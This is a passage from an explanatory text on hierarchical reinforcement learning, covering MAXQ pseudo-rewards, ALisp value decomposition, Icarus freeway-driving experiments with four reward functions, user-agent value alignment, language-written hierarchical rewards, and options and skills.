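The −2 and −6 are the values of the two end states under the best policy for everything that follows, so the designer can set them correctly only by solving the rest of the problem first. In this maze that can be done by counting squares, but it usually isn't possible in a task hard enough to need learning. The values don't have to be exact, since any penalty above 2 on the lower door would be enough for this robot.

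A badly chosen pseudo-reward can do much more harm than having none. Suppose the square in front of the upper door contains a hazard with a reward of −100. The robot should now use the lower door. But if the designer has set a pseudo-reward of −1,000 for leaving by the lower door, the robot uses the upper one and takes the loss of 100. Dietterich notes that the hazard can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much worse a recursively optimal policy can be than a hierarchically optimal one. The robot's behaviour is still easy to predict, and this kind of pseudo-reward would suit a designer who wanted it to use the upper door regardless of the hazard.

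Dietterich considers ways to find the numbers automatically. In a method Dean and Lin proposed in 1995, the computer guesses the numbers, solves all the subtasks, replaces the guesses with the values it has calculated, and repeats. This converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly may take as long as solving the original problem without one. Dietterich used a simpler rule in his own experiments. The designer marks some end states as goals, with a pseudo-reward of 0, and gives all the others the same large penalty, such as −100. This worked well in his test problems, but it gives every goal the same pseudo-reward, so it would not have helped the robot choose between the doors.

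### A robot that walks back and forth for ever

A designer can still make serious errors with this simple rule. Suppose the robot in the two-room maze can also move west, and the designer ends the subtask for the right-hand room when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, counting both as success. Dietterich calls this a very natural definition, since it closely resembles the one for the left-hand room.

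The best policy for the right-hand room is now to head for the nearest of the goal, the upper door and the lower door. A robot that has just come in through the lower door is one move from leaving and six from the goal, so it leaves. It also leaves if it came in through the upper door, because leaving takes one move and reaching the goal takes two. When it is back in the left room, Root calls "leave the room", and the robot returns through the nearest door. Unless it starts on one of a few squares near the goal, it goes back and forth forever, losing 1 for each move, even though each subtask succeeds every time.

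Root can't fix this by learning, because it has only one sensible subtask to call in each room, and both subtasks are working as specified. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here, because for undiscounted tasks it assumes that every deterministic policy has some chance of ending the episode, and this policy has none.

The fix is to count the right-hand subtask as a success only when the robot reaches the goal. The subtask may still end if the robot leaves the room, but the robot then receives the penalty. Dietterich reports from his own experiments that "it is easy to make mistakes" in subtask definitions, and that these mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

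He met a similar problem when he rebuilt Parr and Russell's maze program in MAXQ. One subtask was to get to the end of a hallway and into an intersection. Unless the designer specifies that this must be a different intersection from the one the robot just left, the robot learns to take one step back into the old one, because that is the quickest way to finish the subtask. The HAM didn't need this condition because HAMQ-learning evaluates each choice by its effect on the whole task, and a step back doesn't bring the robot closer to the goal.

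Every feature of the state mattered in this maze, so the subtasks could ignore almost none of them. MAXQ stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for ordinary Q-learning and 4,300 for the HAM. It still learned about ten times as fast as ordinary Q-learning, but Dietterich could not tell whether it had reached a recursively optimal policy.

### A third term for what comes afterwards

MAXQ gives up hierarchical optimality so that its subtasks can ignore most of the state. In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) showed that an agent can keep much of the benefit of hierarchical optimality while still ignoring much of the state. They worked in ALisp, the Lisp version of their language for partial programs.

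They split the value of a choice into three parts:

Q = Qr + Qc + Qe

Qr is the reward while the chosen action or subroutine runs, and Qc is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends. These correspond to V and C in MAXQ. The new term, Qe, is the reward after the subroutine has ended. In the two-room maze, the robot that chose the wrong door would have had these values for its first move:

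| First move | Qr | Qc | Qe | Qr + Qc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, to the lower door | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| North, to the upper door | −1 | −3 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The robot heads south if it uses only the first two terms, but north if it also uses the third, and the designer doesn't have to supply a pseudo-reward.

Each term can leave out different parts of the state. While the taxi is driving to its passenger, neither the reward for the next move nor the reward for the rest of the drive depends on the passenger's destination. Andre and Russell tested the method on two variants of Dietterich's taxi problem. They report that the agents learned better policies faster and that skills learned in one problem carried over to the other.

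The weak point is Qe. It covers everything that happens after the subroutine ends, so it can depend on almost every feature of the world, and the agent may need a great deal of experience to learn it. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, found a way to calculate it instead. The agent learns how likely each choice is to lead to each possible end state of the subroutine. The parent routine already has a value for each of those states, so

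Qe(s, u) = Σ P(s′ | s, u) V(s′)

where u is the choice, the sum is over the end states s′, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′ in the parent. That value includes what happens after the parent ends, which the agent calculates in the same way one level further up. In effect, every routine hands its subroutines a correct set of pseudo-rewards, based on what the agent has learned so far. In MAXQ the designer had to guess them.

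Often the agent can leave out most of this calculation. When the taxi drives to a given square, it ends up there whatever route it takes, so the value of what follows is the same for every route and can't affect the choice. This changes if the taxi has a fuel gauge, because a longer route leaves less fuel. In general, a subroutine has to consider only the features that it can influence and that matter to its parent. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares. She can ignore the stock market while driving, even though it affects her future, because her choice of street has no effect on it.

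Their taxi experiment shows what goes wrong without the third term. It used a six-by-six grid with two waiting passengers, and some passengers were more generous than others. The program fixed the order of events: choose a passenger, drive there, pick up, drive to the destination, drop off. This ruled out the misplaced drop-offs that Dietterich's taxi had to learn to avoid. The learner still had to choose which passenger to serve and which way to drive. Averaged over ten runs, a recursively optimal learner learned a slightly worse policy than the two learners that took account of later rewards. It was too willing to serve generous passengers going to remote places. The subtask of serving a passenger ended at the drop-off, so the learner took no account of being in a far corner when the next passengers appeared. Of the other two, the one that calculated Qe did slightly better than the one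 that learned it directly.

The third term also makes a subroutine's behaviour harder to predict. An ALisp subroutine learns whatever suits the whole task, so a designer can't tell from its definition what it will do, as the loitering mail robots showed. In MAXQ, what a subtask learns depends only on its definition and the behaviour of the subtasks below it, but a careless definition can send the robot back and forth between two rooms.

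### Departing from the hierarchy

MAXQ also allows the agent to stop following its hierarchy, which Dietterich calls non-hierarchical execution. Normally, a subtask keeps control until it ends. In non-hierarchical execution, the agent goes back to Root after every action. It adds up the values along each path from Root down to a single action, then takes the action at the end of the path with the highest total. Sutton and colleagues developed a similar technique for interrupting options.

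Non-hierarchical execution, in which the taxi reconsiders after every move, solves the problem of the passenger who changes destination. The taxi turns round at once, whereas a taxi that follows the tree drives to the old destination before setting off for the new one. In the experiment, the taxi that reconsidered reached the true optimum, as ordinary Q-learning did, but the taxi that followed the tree did not. In the ten-by-ten maze, non-hierarchical execution saved about one move per trip, half of the extra moves the landmarks had added. Dietterich proves that the resulting policy is never worse than the hierarchical policy it is based on, provided the learned values are correct.

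In practice, the values may be wrong where the agent now needs them. Under the tree, Put almost always starts where the taxi has just picked up its passenger, and the next choice comes only when the taxi reaches the destination. The taxi therefore learns the value of Putdown at those squares and hardly anywhere else. If it started reconsidering at every square only after training, it would rely on values it had never properly learned, and Dietterich warns that the results would be "quite bad". He made the change gradually, while the taxi was still exploring. At first it returned to Root only after 500 actions, then after 490, and so on, until from the fiftieth episode it returned after every action. Performance dropped for a time and then recovered.

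Non-hierarchical execution weakens the designer's control because a subtask no longer has to reach an end state before anything else can happen. Every action still comes from a path through the tree, so an empty taxi still never tries to put a passenger down. If the rule about end states was only there to speed up learning, dropping it does no harm. But suppose a designer gave a robot the subtask "fold the arm" and relied on it to finish before the robot drove off. With non-hierarchical execution, the robot could set off with its arm half folded as soon as driving had the higher value. To prevent this, the designer would have to forbid driving in every state where the arm is out. Parr's suggestion of letting a robot jump between places in its HAM carries the same risk.

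This freedom does not help the robot in the two-room maze. In the left room, Root can call only "leave the room", and the value of what comes afterwards is attached to that call as a whole, not to the individual moves. Going north and going south still differ only in the distance to a door, so the robot takes the nearest door no matter how often it reconsiders.

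## One driving program and four reward functions

Icarus is a programming language for agents that learn. Its agents return to the top of their hierarchy after every action from the first step, whereas Dietterich's taxi did so only once training was well under way. Like a HAM, an Icarus program fixes part of the behaviour and leaves some choices open. Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001), in *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents*, tried Icarus on a vehicle control task. A later experiment on a simulated freeway kept the program the same and changed the reward, to show how much of the driving the program and the reward each determined.

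### Legal behaviour and preferences

The later experiment tested what Shapiro and Langley (2002), in *Separating Skills from Preference*, called the separation hypothesis. Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, state it as the claim that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives". "Legal" here means permitted by the program, not by traffic law.

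Game-playing programs commonly work this way. In a chess program, one part generates the moves that the rules allow, and a scoring function ranks them. A programmer can rewrite the scoring function to make the program play more aggressively, and it will still make only legal moves. If the same separation works for other agents, a designer can define the legal behaviour once and leave the preferences to learning or to the user.

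### A program that starts again on every cycle

The freeway is an endless loop with three lanes, no entrances or exits, and several hundred cars. All but one follow fixed rules. The learning car can sense its target speed, the relative speeds of the cars around it, the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and whether it is safe to change lanes. It has six actions: speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, cruise, move left, move right, and emergency brake. The top level of its program has five clauses.

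| Clause, in order | When it applies | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | A collision is imminent | Brakes |
| Avoid trouble ahead | A slower car is ahead in the same lane | Chooses between cruising, slowing down, moving left and moving right |
| Get to target speed | The car is too slow or too fast | Speeds up or slows down |
| Avoid trouble behind | A faster car is approaching from behind | Chooses between several reactions |
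| Cruise | None of the above | Keeps its speed and lane |

On every cycle, Icarus starts at the top of the list and carries out the first clause that applies. The order of the clauses therefore sets priorities that learning cannot change. A car that is speeding up will brake on the next cycle if a collision is imminent, because the brake clause comes first.

Much of the driving does not depend on learning. A car behind a slower one cannot speed up, whatever values it learns for its options. A car below its target speed with no slower car ahead has to speed up, even if its reward penalizes every change of speed.

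### How the choices get their values

Icarus keeps a value estimate for every plan in the program, from Drive at the top to single actions such as slowing down. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the car's current observations, and learning adjusts the weights.

The code for slowing down doesn't need to refer to other traffic, but the value of slowing down depends heavily on how close the next car is. Icarus therefore passes observations down the hierarchy. "Avoid trouble ahead" measures the distance to the car in front, and every plan below it can use that distance in its value estimate without the programmer passing it explicitly. MAXQ does nearly the opposite, since its subtasks learn faster by leaving out whatever parts of the state they can.

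The learning rule, SHARSHA, extends a standard rule called SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it corrects each estimate using the action the agent takes next, where Q-learning uses the best action available. SHARSHA applies this to the whole stack of plans that led to an action. In the notation used for Q-learning, it corrects the estimate for every plan f on the old stack:

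Q(f, x) ← Q(f, x) + α [ r + γ Q(a′, x′) − Q(f, x) ]

Here x stands for the observations available to f, a′ is the action at the bottom of the new stack, and x′ stands for the observations available to a′. SHARSHA uses the bottom action because it has inherited the most information.

Suppose the car speeds up to reach its target speed, so the stack is Drive, Get to target speed, Speed up. It then comes up behind a slower car and slows down. If the reward was 2, γ is 0.9 and slowing down has an estimated value of 30, all three estimates on the old stack move towards 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29.

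Shapiro proved in 2001 that SHARSHA converges under common Markov assumptions. These assumptions hold at best approximately on the freeway, because the car senses only its immediate neighbours and what happens next also depends on traffic further away.

### Four drivers with the same program

Shapiro and Langley gave the same program four different reward functions. Three use the difference between the car's speed and its target speed, or the time to impact (the distance to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing). The other, for a driver carrying an imaginary goldfish bowl, penalizes manoeuvres.

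| Driver | Reward | Notable behaviour after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Penalty for departing from the target speed | Followed other cars closely |
| Safe | Penalty for short times to impact, ahead and behind | Kept the longest following distance and strayed furthest from its target speed |
| Goldfish | Penalty for speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes | Kept the shortest following distance and cut in front of faster cars least often |
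| Reckless | Bonus for short times to impact, penalty for departing from the target speed | Sought out near misses |

The safe driver kept its distance, and the driver penalized for every lane change rarely cut anyone off, as their rewards would lead us to expect. The rewards explain less directly why the safe driver strayed further from its target speed than any other driver. Its reward has no term for that speed, so it isn't penalized for going slowly, and slowing down is an easy way to avoid getting close to the car ahead. The program makes it return to its target speed only when there is no slower car in front.

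The goldfish driver's reward doesn't refer to other cars. The driver tailgated because it avoided changing speed and so crept up on any slower car, which Shapiro and Gervasio call a cruise control effect. A passenger who wanted a smooth ride for a goldfish would get one, but the car would follow the one in front uncomfortably closely.

The goldfish driver even followed more closely than the reckless driver, which had a bonus for near misses. This may be because the bonus depends on time to impact. A car 10 metres behind another and gaining half a metre per second is 20 seconds from impact. A car 30 metres behind and gaining 6 metres per second is 5 seconds from impact, so it earns a larger bonus even though it is three times as far away.

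The experiment supports the separation hypothesis, since one program produced four clearly different drivers. It is weaker evidence that a designer can predict what kind of driver a reward will produce. Shapiro and Gervasio explain the safe driver's speed and the goldfish driver's tailgating convincingly, but only after seeing them.

### A guarantee that depends on the brakes

The program keeps the reckless driver from ramming the car in front. When a collision is imminent, the first clause makes the car brake, leaving no choice for the reward to influence. Shapiro and Gervasio say that this lets designers write any reward function for Icarus agents.

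That is true only if the brake always works. In the simulator, emergency braking instantly slows the car enough to avoid hitting the one in front. A real car needs some distance to slow down. If it is closing at 10 metres per second and can decelerate at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 10² / (2 × 7), or about 7 metres, to match the speed of a car ahead that is travelling steadily, so a clause that took effect at 5 metres would be too late.

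On a real road, the guarantee would therefore depend on the threshold in the clause, and on the sensors, tyres and road surface. The reward would matter again too, because a safe driver would rarely need the emergency brake, whereas a reckless one would learn to spend its time close to the threshold, where a small error causes a crash. The clause protects only against hitting the car in front. A car that stops abruptly may be hit from behind, and the reckless driver earns a bonus for short times to impact with the car behind too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they checked, so designers can't count on getting the reward right.

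A restriction can also fail because the agent can change it. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes a version of Icarus that repairs the conditions of its skills when they fail. This helps if the designer got a condition wrong, but a designer who relies on a condition to prohibit something would have to exempt it from repair.

### Why 24 entries beat 20,000

Shapiro and colleagues also measured how the program's structure affected learning. They compared two Icarus agents with the same reward. One used the driving program, and the other used a flat program that allowed every feasible action in every situation. They expected the structured agent to learn faster but end up with a lower reward, because it had fewer policies to choose from.

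The structured agent learned about a hundred times as fast as the flat agent, and it was still ahead after 250,000 iterations. The likely reason is that the flat program had more than 20,000 state-action pairs and the structured program had 24, which the researchers counted only after producing the learning curves. Spread evenly, 250,000 iterations would give the flat agent about 12 tries at each pair and the structured agent more than 10,000. In traffic the tries are far from even, so the flat agent probably had almost no experience of many of its pairs.

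The abstract of the 2001 paper says that background knowledge improved "asymptotic performance", which normally means performance in the limit of endless training. The experiment can't show that, because the flat agent could in principle do everything the structured agent could, which made its best policy at least as good. Shapiro and Gervasio therefore attribute the result to the flat agent's failure to find the better policy in any reasonable time. In terms of the identity for lost value, the flat agent lost a great deal to incomplete learning and nothing to constraints.

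Longer training might not have closed the gap completely, since both agents estimated values with weighted sums, which may be too simple to represent the best policy. It is also unknown how much the driving program lowers the best achievable reward, but the experiment shows that this reduction is smaller than what the flat agent lost by not finishing learning.

### Matching the reward to the user

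If a designer relies on the reward to settle the choices that the program leaves open, the reward must represent what the user wants. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, treat this as a delegation problem in which the user and the agent perceive the world in different terms. The goldfish's owner cares about spilled water, which the car can't detect. The car can detect its own changes of speed and lane.

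Their solution has two parts. Structural alignment means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also count in the agent's reward. Functional alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. Given structural alignment, the designer can achieve functional alignment by setting the agent's reward for each situation x that it can perceive to the user's expected utility in that situation:

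R(x) = E[ U | x ]

Suppose a spill is worth −10 to the owner. If one in 100 speed changes and one in 20 lane changes cause a spill, the reward should be −0.1 for a speed change and −0.5 for a lane change.

To see why this works, consider a single decision. The user's expected utility under a policy π is

E[ U | π ] = Σ P(x | π) E[ U | x, π ] = Σ P(x | π) R(x)

where the sums are over the situations x. The second step is valid only if the policy makes no further difference to the user once x is known, which is what structural alignment requires. The expected reward then equals the user's expected utility for every policy, so the best policy for the agent is also the best one for the user.

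Potholes in the right-hand lane would break the condition if the reward depended on lane changes but not on which lane the car was in. Two policies with the same number of manoeuvres would then earn the same reward, even though one spilled more water. The designer could fix this by adding either the lane or a surrogate feature to the reward, such as a reading from a vibration sensor under the bowl.

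Shapiro proved that a designer can always achieve structural alignment, because in the worst case x can include everything the agent does and observes. But the user then has to answer a very large number of questions. Six actions over ten steps give more than 60 million possible sequences, before counting anything the agent observes. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the assessment can become very large without good surrogate features.

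In return, the designer gets the "be all you can be" guarantee that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximize the user's utility. The designer knows this before the agent starts learning. The guarantee doesn't cover how good the result will be. The program may exclude the action the owner would have liked best, and an agent that hasn't finished learning may still drive badly. The owner also isn't told how the car will drive, only that its best policy is the best available one for the fish.

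Shapiro and Gervasio hoped to avoid long questionnaires by learning from users' choices. Gervasio had worked on INCA, an assistant for scheduling the response to accidents with hazardous materials. INCA shows the user several candidate schedules and, when the user picks one to develop further, adjusts the weights in its scoring function to fit the choice. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to build similar methods into Icarus.

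### What users leave out because it seems inevitable

A user who answers such questions has to imagine how the agent will behave, and may be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that this is a basic cause of misstated objectives, even when the objective is a simple goal instead of a reward function. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting it to use good leaves. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard.

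They call a stated goal misaligned if the robot could carry out at least one sequence of actions that achieves the stated goal but not the user's true goal. Whether a goal is well stated therefore depends on what the robot can do. If its program kept it away from the poor leaves, "make tea" could be an adequate instruction. Under this definition, giving the robot new abilities can make an aligned goal misaligned. Removing actions never does, although it may make the goal impossible to achieve.

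Mechergui and Sreedharan don't think it helps to ask users whether they have stated everything they want, because nobody would think to add that tea should contain water. Their robot instead uses a plan the user suggests, even if it can't follow that plan. Suppose the user tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot can't climb. The robot works out what the user expects to be true at the end: there is tea, it contains good leaves, and the robot has used the ladder. The true goal must be among these facts, so the robot can ask about them and then look for its own way to get the good leaves.

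Sreedharan also worked on a narrower version of the problem, in which users don't state a wish because they expect it to come true anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist wants to see the city centre on the way and assumes that every route passes through it. But some roads are closed, and the agent knows about a metro the tourist has never heard of.

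This is a hard case for Shapiro's assessment procedure. Suppose the tourist values the whole trip at 10, of which 4 is for seeing the centre. The tourist rates "arriving at the museum" at 10, so the agent gets a reward of 10 for a metro trip that is worth only 6 to the tourist. Structural alignment has failed because the route affects the tourist's utility but isn't a feature in the reward. If it were, the tourist could rate arriving with and without a view of the centre separately. But a designer who shares the tourist's assumption has no reason to include the route. The proof that alignment is always possible doesn't help the designer notice that alignment is missing. The goldfish owner could make the same mistake by assuming that a smooth driver also keeps its distance.

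Tulli and colleagues have the agent search for such omissions. They define a bottleneck as a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal. The agent considers a range of beliefs the user might have about the city, finds the bottlenecks under each, and treats them all as places the user may want to visit. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the agent uses a version of the problem without chance events and gives the goal a positive reward and the state a larger penalty. If the best policy still has a positive value, some path to the goal avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck.

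The agent then checks which of these places it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit them all, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise, it first asks about the places that no successful route can include, because until it knows about those, it can't tell whether the user's wishes are achievable. Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with these questions minimizes the expected cost of asking.

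The tourist would see the centre if the agent could still get there, or would at least be told that it couldn't. But the method works only if the user answers correctly and the set of possible beliefs includes the user's own. It also detects only states the user expects the agent to pass through. Keeping a safe distance is a condition on the whole journey, so the goldfish owner would need a different method.

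### Rewards for how a task is done

The reckless driver's reward took the same form for every choice, whatever plan the car was following. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, by Qian, Diaz and colleagues (February 2026), proposes giving a hierarchical agent separate rewards for which subtask it chooses and how it carries that subtask out. The user describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model writes the rewards.

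The agent has a high-level policy that picks the next subtask and a low-level policy that picks the actions within it. Their rewards are

r_low(s, o, a) = p(s, o, a) + d_low(s, o, a)

r_high(o⁻, s, o) = t(s, o) + d_high(o⁻, s, o)

where s is the state, a the action, o the current subtask and o⁻ the previous one. The term p is a pseudo-reward for completing the subtask, and t is the task's own reward, added up while the subtask runs. The designed rewards, d_low and d_high, express what the user asked for. The aim is to find the pair of designed rewards whose trained policies score best on a fitness function, which measures how well the agent satisfies the user. That score isn't available during training.

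An ordinary, flat reward depends only on s and a. Qian and colleagues prove that some requirements can't be expressed that way. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry apples and eggs to the sink and should never deliver the same kind of item twice in a row. It has delivered one apple and one egg, and it is back at the table. It should now take an egg if the apple came last, and an apple if the egg came last. If the state doesn't record the order, a flat reward has to be the same in both cases. A flat reward also can't express the rule that the robot should keep away from a stool when it is going to fetch an egg but not when it is going to fetch an apple, because the robot's position doesn't show which item it is going to fetch.

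This limit depends on what the state contains. If a designer added the previous delivery and the current subtask to the state, a flat reward could refer to them. The hierarchical version does much the same by including the previous subtask in the state for high-level decisions.

Their algorithm, Language to Hierarchical Rewards or L2HR, gives the language model a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code, the lists of subtasks and actions, and the user's requirements. It then proceeds in two stages:

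1. The language model writes several versions of the low-level reward. L2HR discards code that has errors or refers to variables that don't exist, trains a low-level policy with each remaining version, and keeps the policies that complete their subtasks often enough.
2. The language model writes several versions of the high-level reward. L2HR trains high-level policies on top of the low-level ones it has kept, and returns those that earn enough of the task's own reward.

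Qian and colleagues tested L2HR in three simulations. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, to write 24 candidate rewards for each setting. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting another, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated household, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and avoid a stool when handling eggs. In Kitchen, it had to chop the ingredients for a salad in a given order. The low-level policies in Kitchen were fixed, so the agent learned only which subtasks to choose.

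The table shows how many trained policies reached the highest possible combined score for the task and the requirements. For the designed rewards, it includes only policies that completed the task.

| Simulation | Task reward only | Flat designed reward | Hierarchical designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

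The differences are large, but the numbers of policies are small. The hierarchical figures correspond to 9 out of 13 policies for Rescue World and 13 out of 14 for Kitchen.

In iTHOR, policies trained with flat rewards did worse than those trained on the task reward alone, with an average total score of 3.3 compared with 12.3. Policies trained with hierarchical rewards averaged 37.7. The language model had written flat rewards that penalized the robot for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an item, so the robot didn't learn to avoid the stool on the way. In Rescue World, where a flat reward can't refer to the last delivery, the model's flat rewards often used a made-up variable for it or tried to infer it from the agent's location.

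Kitchen is a fairer comparison, because a flat reward can express the chopping order there. However, which ingredient the agent is chopping has to be computed from coordinates, and only one of the flat candidates did this correctly. A hierarchical reward can refer to the subtask "chop onion" directly, so its advantage in Kitchen comes from being easier to write.

People who watched videos of the agents also saw the difference. For each of two simulations, fifteen participants rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. For finishing one type of supply before starting another, the hierarchical agents averaged 4.76 and the flat ones 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two methods got similar ratings for avoiding hazards in Rescue World, where the agent can tell from the state whether it is carrying something.

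L2HR doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will follow the instructions. Its filters check whether the agent completes its subtasks and earns the task's reward, so a policy that ignores the user's requirements can still pass. In Rescue World, 4 of the 13 hierarchical policies that completed the task fell short of the best possible total. A designer who could write a partial program could fix the chopping order in advance so that no policy could break it. Describing the order in a sentence is much less work, but someone has to watch the trained agents to find the ones that don't follow it.

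## Options: adding ready-made behaviours instead of removing actions

HAMs, MAXQ and Icarus all take decisions away from the agent. A designer can instead leave every decision to the agent and add routines for it to choose from, hoping that good routines will speed up learning. Sutton and colleagues call these routines options.

### What an option consists of

An option has three parts. The start set lists the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy chooses the actions while the option runs. The termination condition gives, for every state, the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives there. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot has an option for opening doors. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open.

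A single action also fits this definition. It can start wherever the action is available, and it always ends after one step. The agent can therefore keep "step left" and "go to the door" in the same table and learn about both with the SMDP version of Q-learning.

How much control options give the designer depends on whether the agent can still choose single steps. If so, it can do everything it could do before, so V* is unchanged and the best policy remains learnable. An option's start set limits only when that option can begin, so a robot whose door-opening option can't start in the laboratory can still open the laboratory door one movement at a time. If the designer removes the single steps, the agent can do only what it can build from the options, and the most it can achieve is V*(permitted), as with a HAM.

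A designer can easily impose such a restriction by accident. Suppose the robot in the ten-cell room can't take single steps and has only four options, which move it up, down, left or right until a wall stops it. The near door is above the middle cell of the upper row, and no sequence of these options from the start stops in that cell. The robot therefore can't leave by that door, and its best return falls from 8.1 to 5.9, although none of the options refers to the door. Adding the single steps makes a return of 8.1 possible again.

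### Four rooms and eight hallway options

Sutton and colleagues tested options in their four-room grid, where hallways connect neighbouring rooms. Each room has two hallway options, one for each exit, for a total of eight. A hallway option takes the shortest path to its hallway while avoiding the other, and it ends when the agent leaves the room.

The first experiment was on planning. The computer had a full model of the grid, and the goal was in a hallway. It swept through the grid repeatedly, recalculating the value of every cell from the values of the cells it leads to. Correct values spread by one cell per sweep when the computer planned with single steps. Hallway options spread them by a whole room per sweep, and two sweeps were enough to find an optimal policy.

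The next experiment compared three robots that had to learn by trial and error. One had only single steps, one had only hallway options, and one had both. When the goal was in a hallway, the two robots with options reached it much sooner, even in the first episode, and stayed ahead. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the robot with only hallway options did worst in the long run because none of its options stopped at the goal. The best it could do was go back and forth between hallways until a slip happened to land it there. The robot with both still learned quickly at first, and it could also learn the last few steps to the goal.

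A designer who allows only hallway options therefore has to know that the goal will be in a hallway. Allowing primitive actions as well removes this requirement, but it also means the designer can't rule out any behaviour.

### Why a correct option can slow learning

Added options can slow learning even though they forbid nothing. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) showed this in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. They used a similar four-room grid, with the start in the upper left room and the goal near the lower right corner. Their robot had the usual single steps and four options, each of which took it to one of the four doorways by the best route from anywhere in the grid. It learned much more slowly than a robot with no options.

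The problem arises before the robot first finds the goal. All its values are still zero, so it chooses at random. The goal is at least five steps from every doorway, and whenever the robot picks an option, it goes back to a doorway and loses its progress. If it is equally likely to pick any of the four single steps and four options, it will take five single steps in a row only about once in 32 attempts, and most of those walks won't lead to the goal.

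Jong and colleagues found two ways around this problem. One robot received its options only after 20 episodes, when it had already learned not to leave the goal's room. Another had them from the start but couldn't use them in that room. Both robots did better than the one without options. But both methods depend on withholding options at the right time or place, and the second requires the designer to know which room contains the goal.

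A common remedy for poor exploration is to start with value estimates that are much too high, so that the agent tries everything until experience lowers them. This removed the harm done by the options, but also their benefit. Before the robot can settle on an option, it has to learn that none of the alternatives is better, so it tries all the single steps anyway. Jong and colleagues gave one robot an option that followed the best route to the goal, and that robot learned no faster than one with only single steps.

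They also suspected that earlier studies had overstated the benefit of options. Programs that discover options often learn each option's policy by replaying stored experience, which is a powerful technique in itself. In their test, one robot used replay to learn doorway options after 20 episodes, while another used it only to update its ordinary Q-values. Both improved by the same amount.

Removing actions helped far more reliably. One robot was limited to options outside the goal's room and to single steps inside it. It learned very quickly because it had to make decisions in only a small part of the 104-cell grid. It would have kept this advantage even with optimistic starting values, since it couldn't waste time on steps it wasn't allowed to take. The old problem returned when Jong and colleagues also let it use options in the goal's room.

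### When a skill pays for itself

These experiments used one small grid. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for a general rule. Their theory covers worlds in which every action has a certain outcome and the only reward is at the goal. They use "skill" for a routine that the agent can choose like an action, and they measure the difficulty of learning from experience as

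difficulty = number of available choices × average length of the shortest solution

Suppose an agent has four actions and the shortest solutions average 20 steps, so the difficulty, measured as actions times steps, is 80. Adding one skill gives the agent five choices, which lowers the difficulty only if solutions now average fewer than 16 steps. With ten added skills, solutions would have to average fewer than about 5.7 steps.

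Finding the goal is a separate difficulty. Li and colleagues measure it by how unlikely an agent is to reach the goal by choosing at random. They prove that in some worlds a set of skills can make the goal easier to find but make it harder to learn from experience. Their results suggest that skills generally help exploration more than they help learning from experience.

Skills can shorten solutions more when the solutions share patterns. A walk down a long corridor repeats the same move, so one skill can replace most of it. The solutions to a scrambled Rubik's cube look much more like random sequences. Li and colleagues define a measure of incompressibility, which is high when solutions share few patterns, and prove that high incompressibility limits how much skills can help. They also prove that in some environments, every possible set of the simplest skills, which are fixed sequences of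 actions, makes learning harder.

They also tested skills that a program had discovered automatically in four worlds.

| World | Incompressibility | Training needed with skills, as a share of training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Grid beside a cliff | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| Sliding puzzle with eight tiles | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from only four worlds. The table also can't show whether skills ever increased the training needed, because Li and colleagues entered a share of 1 whenever skills failed to reduce it.

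### Leaving an option early

So far, the agent has followed every option until it ended. Sutton and colleagues also let it reconsider after each step. If the agent is in state s and following option o, it compares the value of carrying on with the value of choosing afresh, and switches if

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Interrupting an option to switch to one with a higher value provably never makes the policy worse, and it makes the policy strictly better from any state where there is some chance of such a switch. The proof assumes that the values are correct. Interruption takes almost no extra computation, because the agent has already calculated these values to choose its options.

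In one example, a robot crosses an open area using seven landmarks. Each option takes it straight to one landmark. If the robot finishes every option, the journey takes 600 steps. If it may leave options early, it cuts the corners and needs 474, close to the minimum of 425. In another, one option moves a weight to position 1 and brings it to rest there, and a second does the same for position 2. Finishing both takes over 200 steps because the weight has to stop at position 1. If the first option may end early, the weight passes position 1 without stopping and reaches position 2 after 121 steps.

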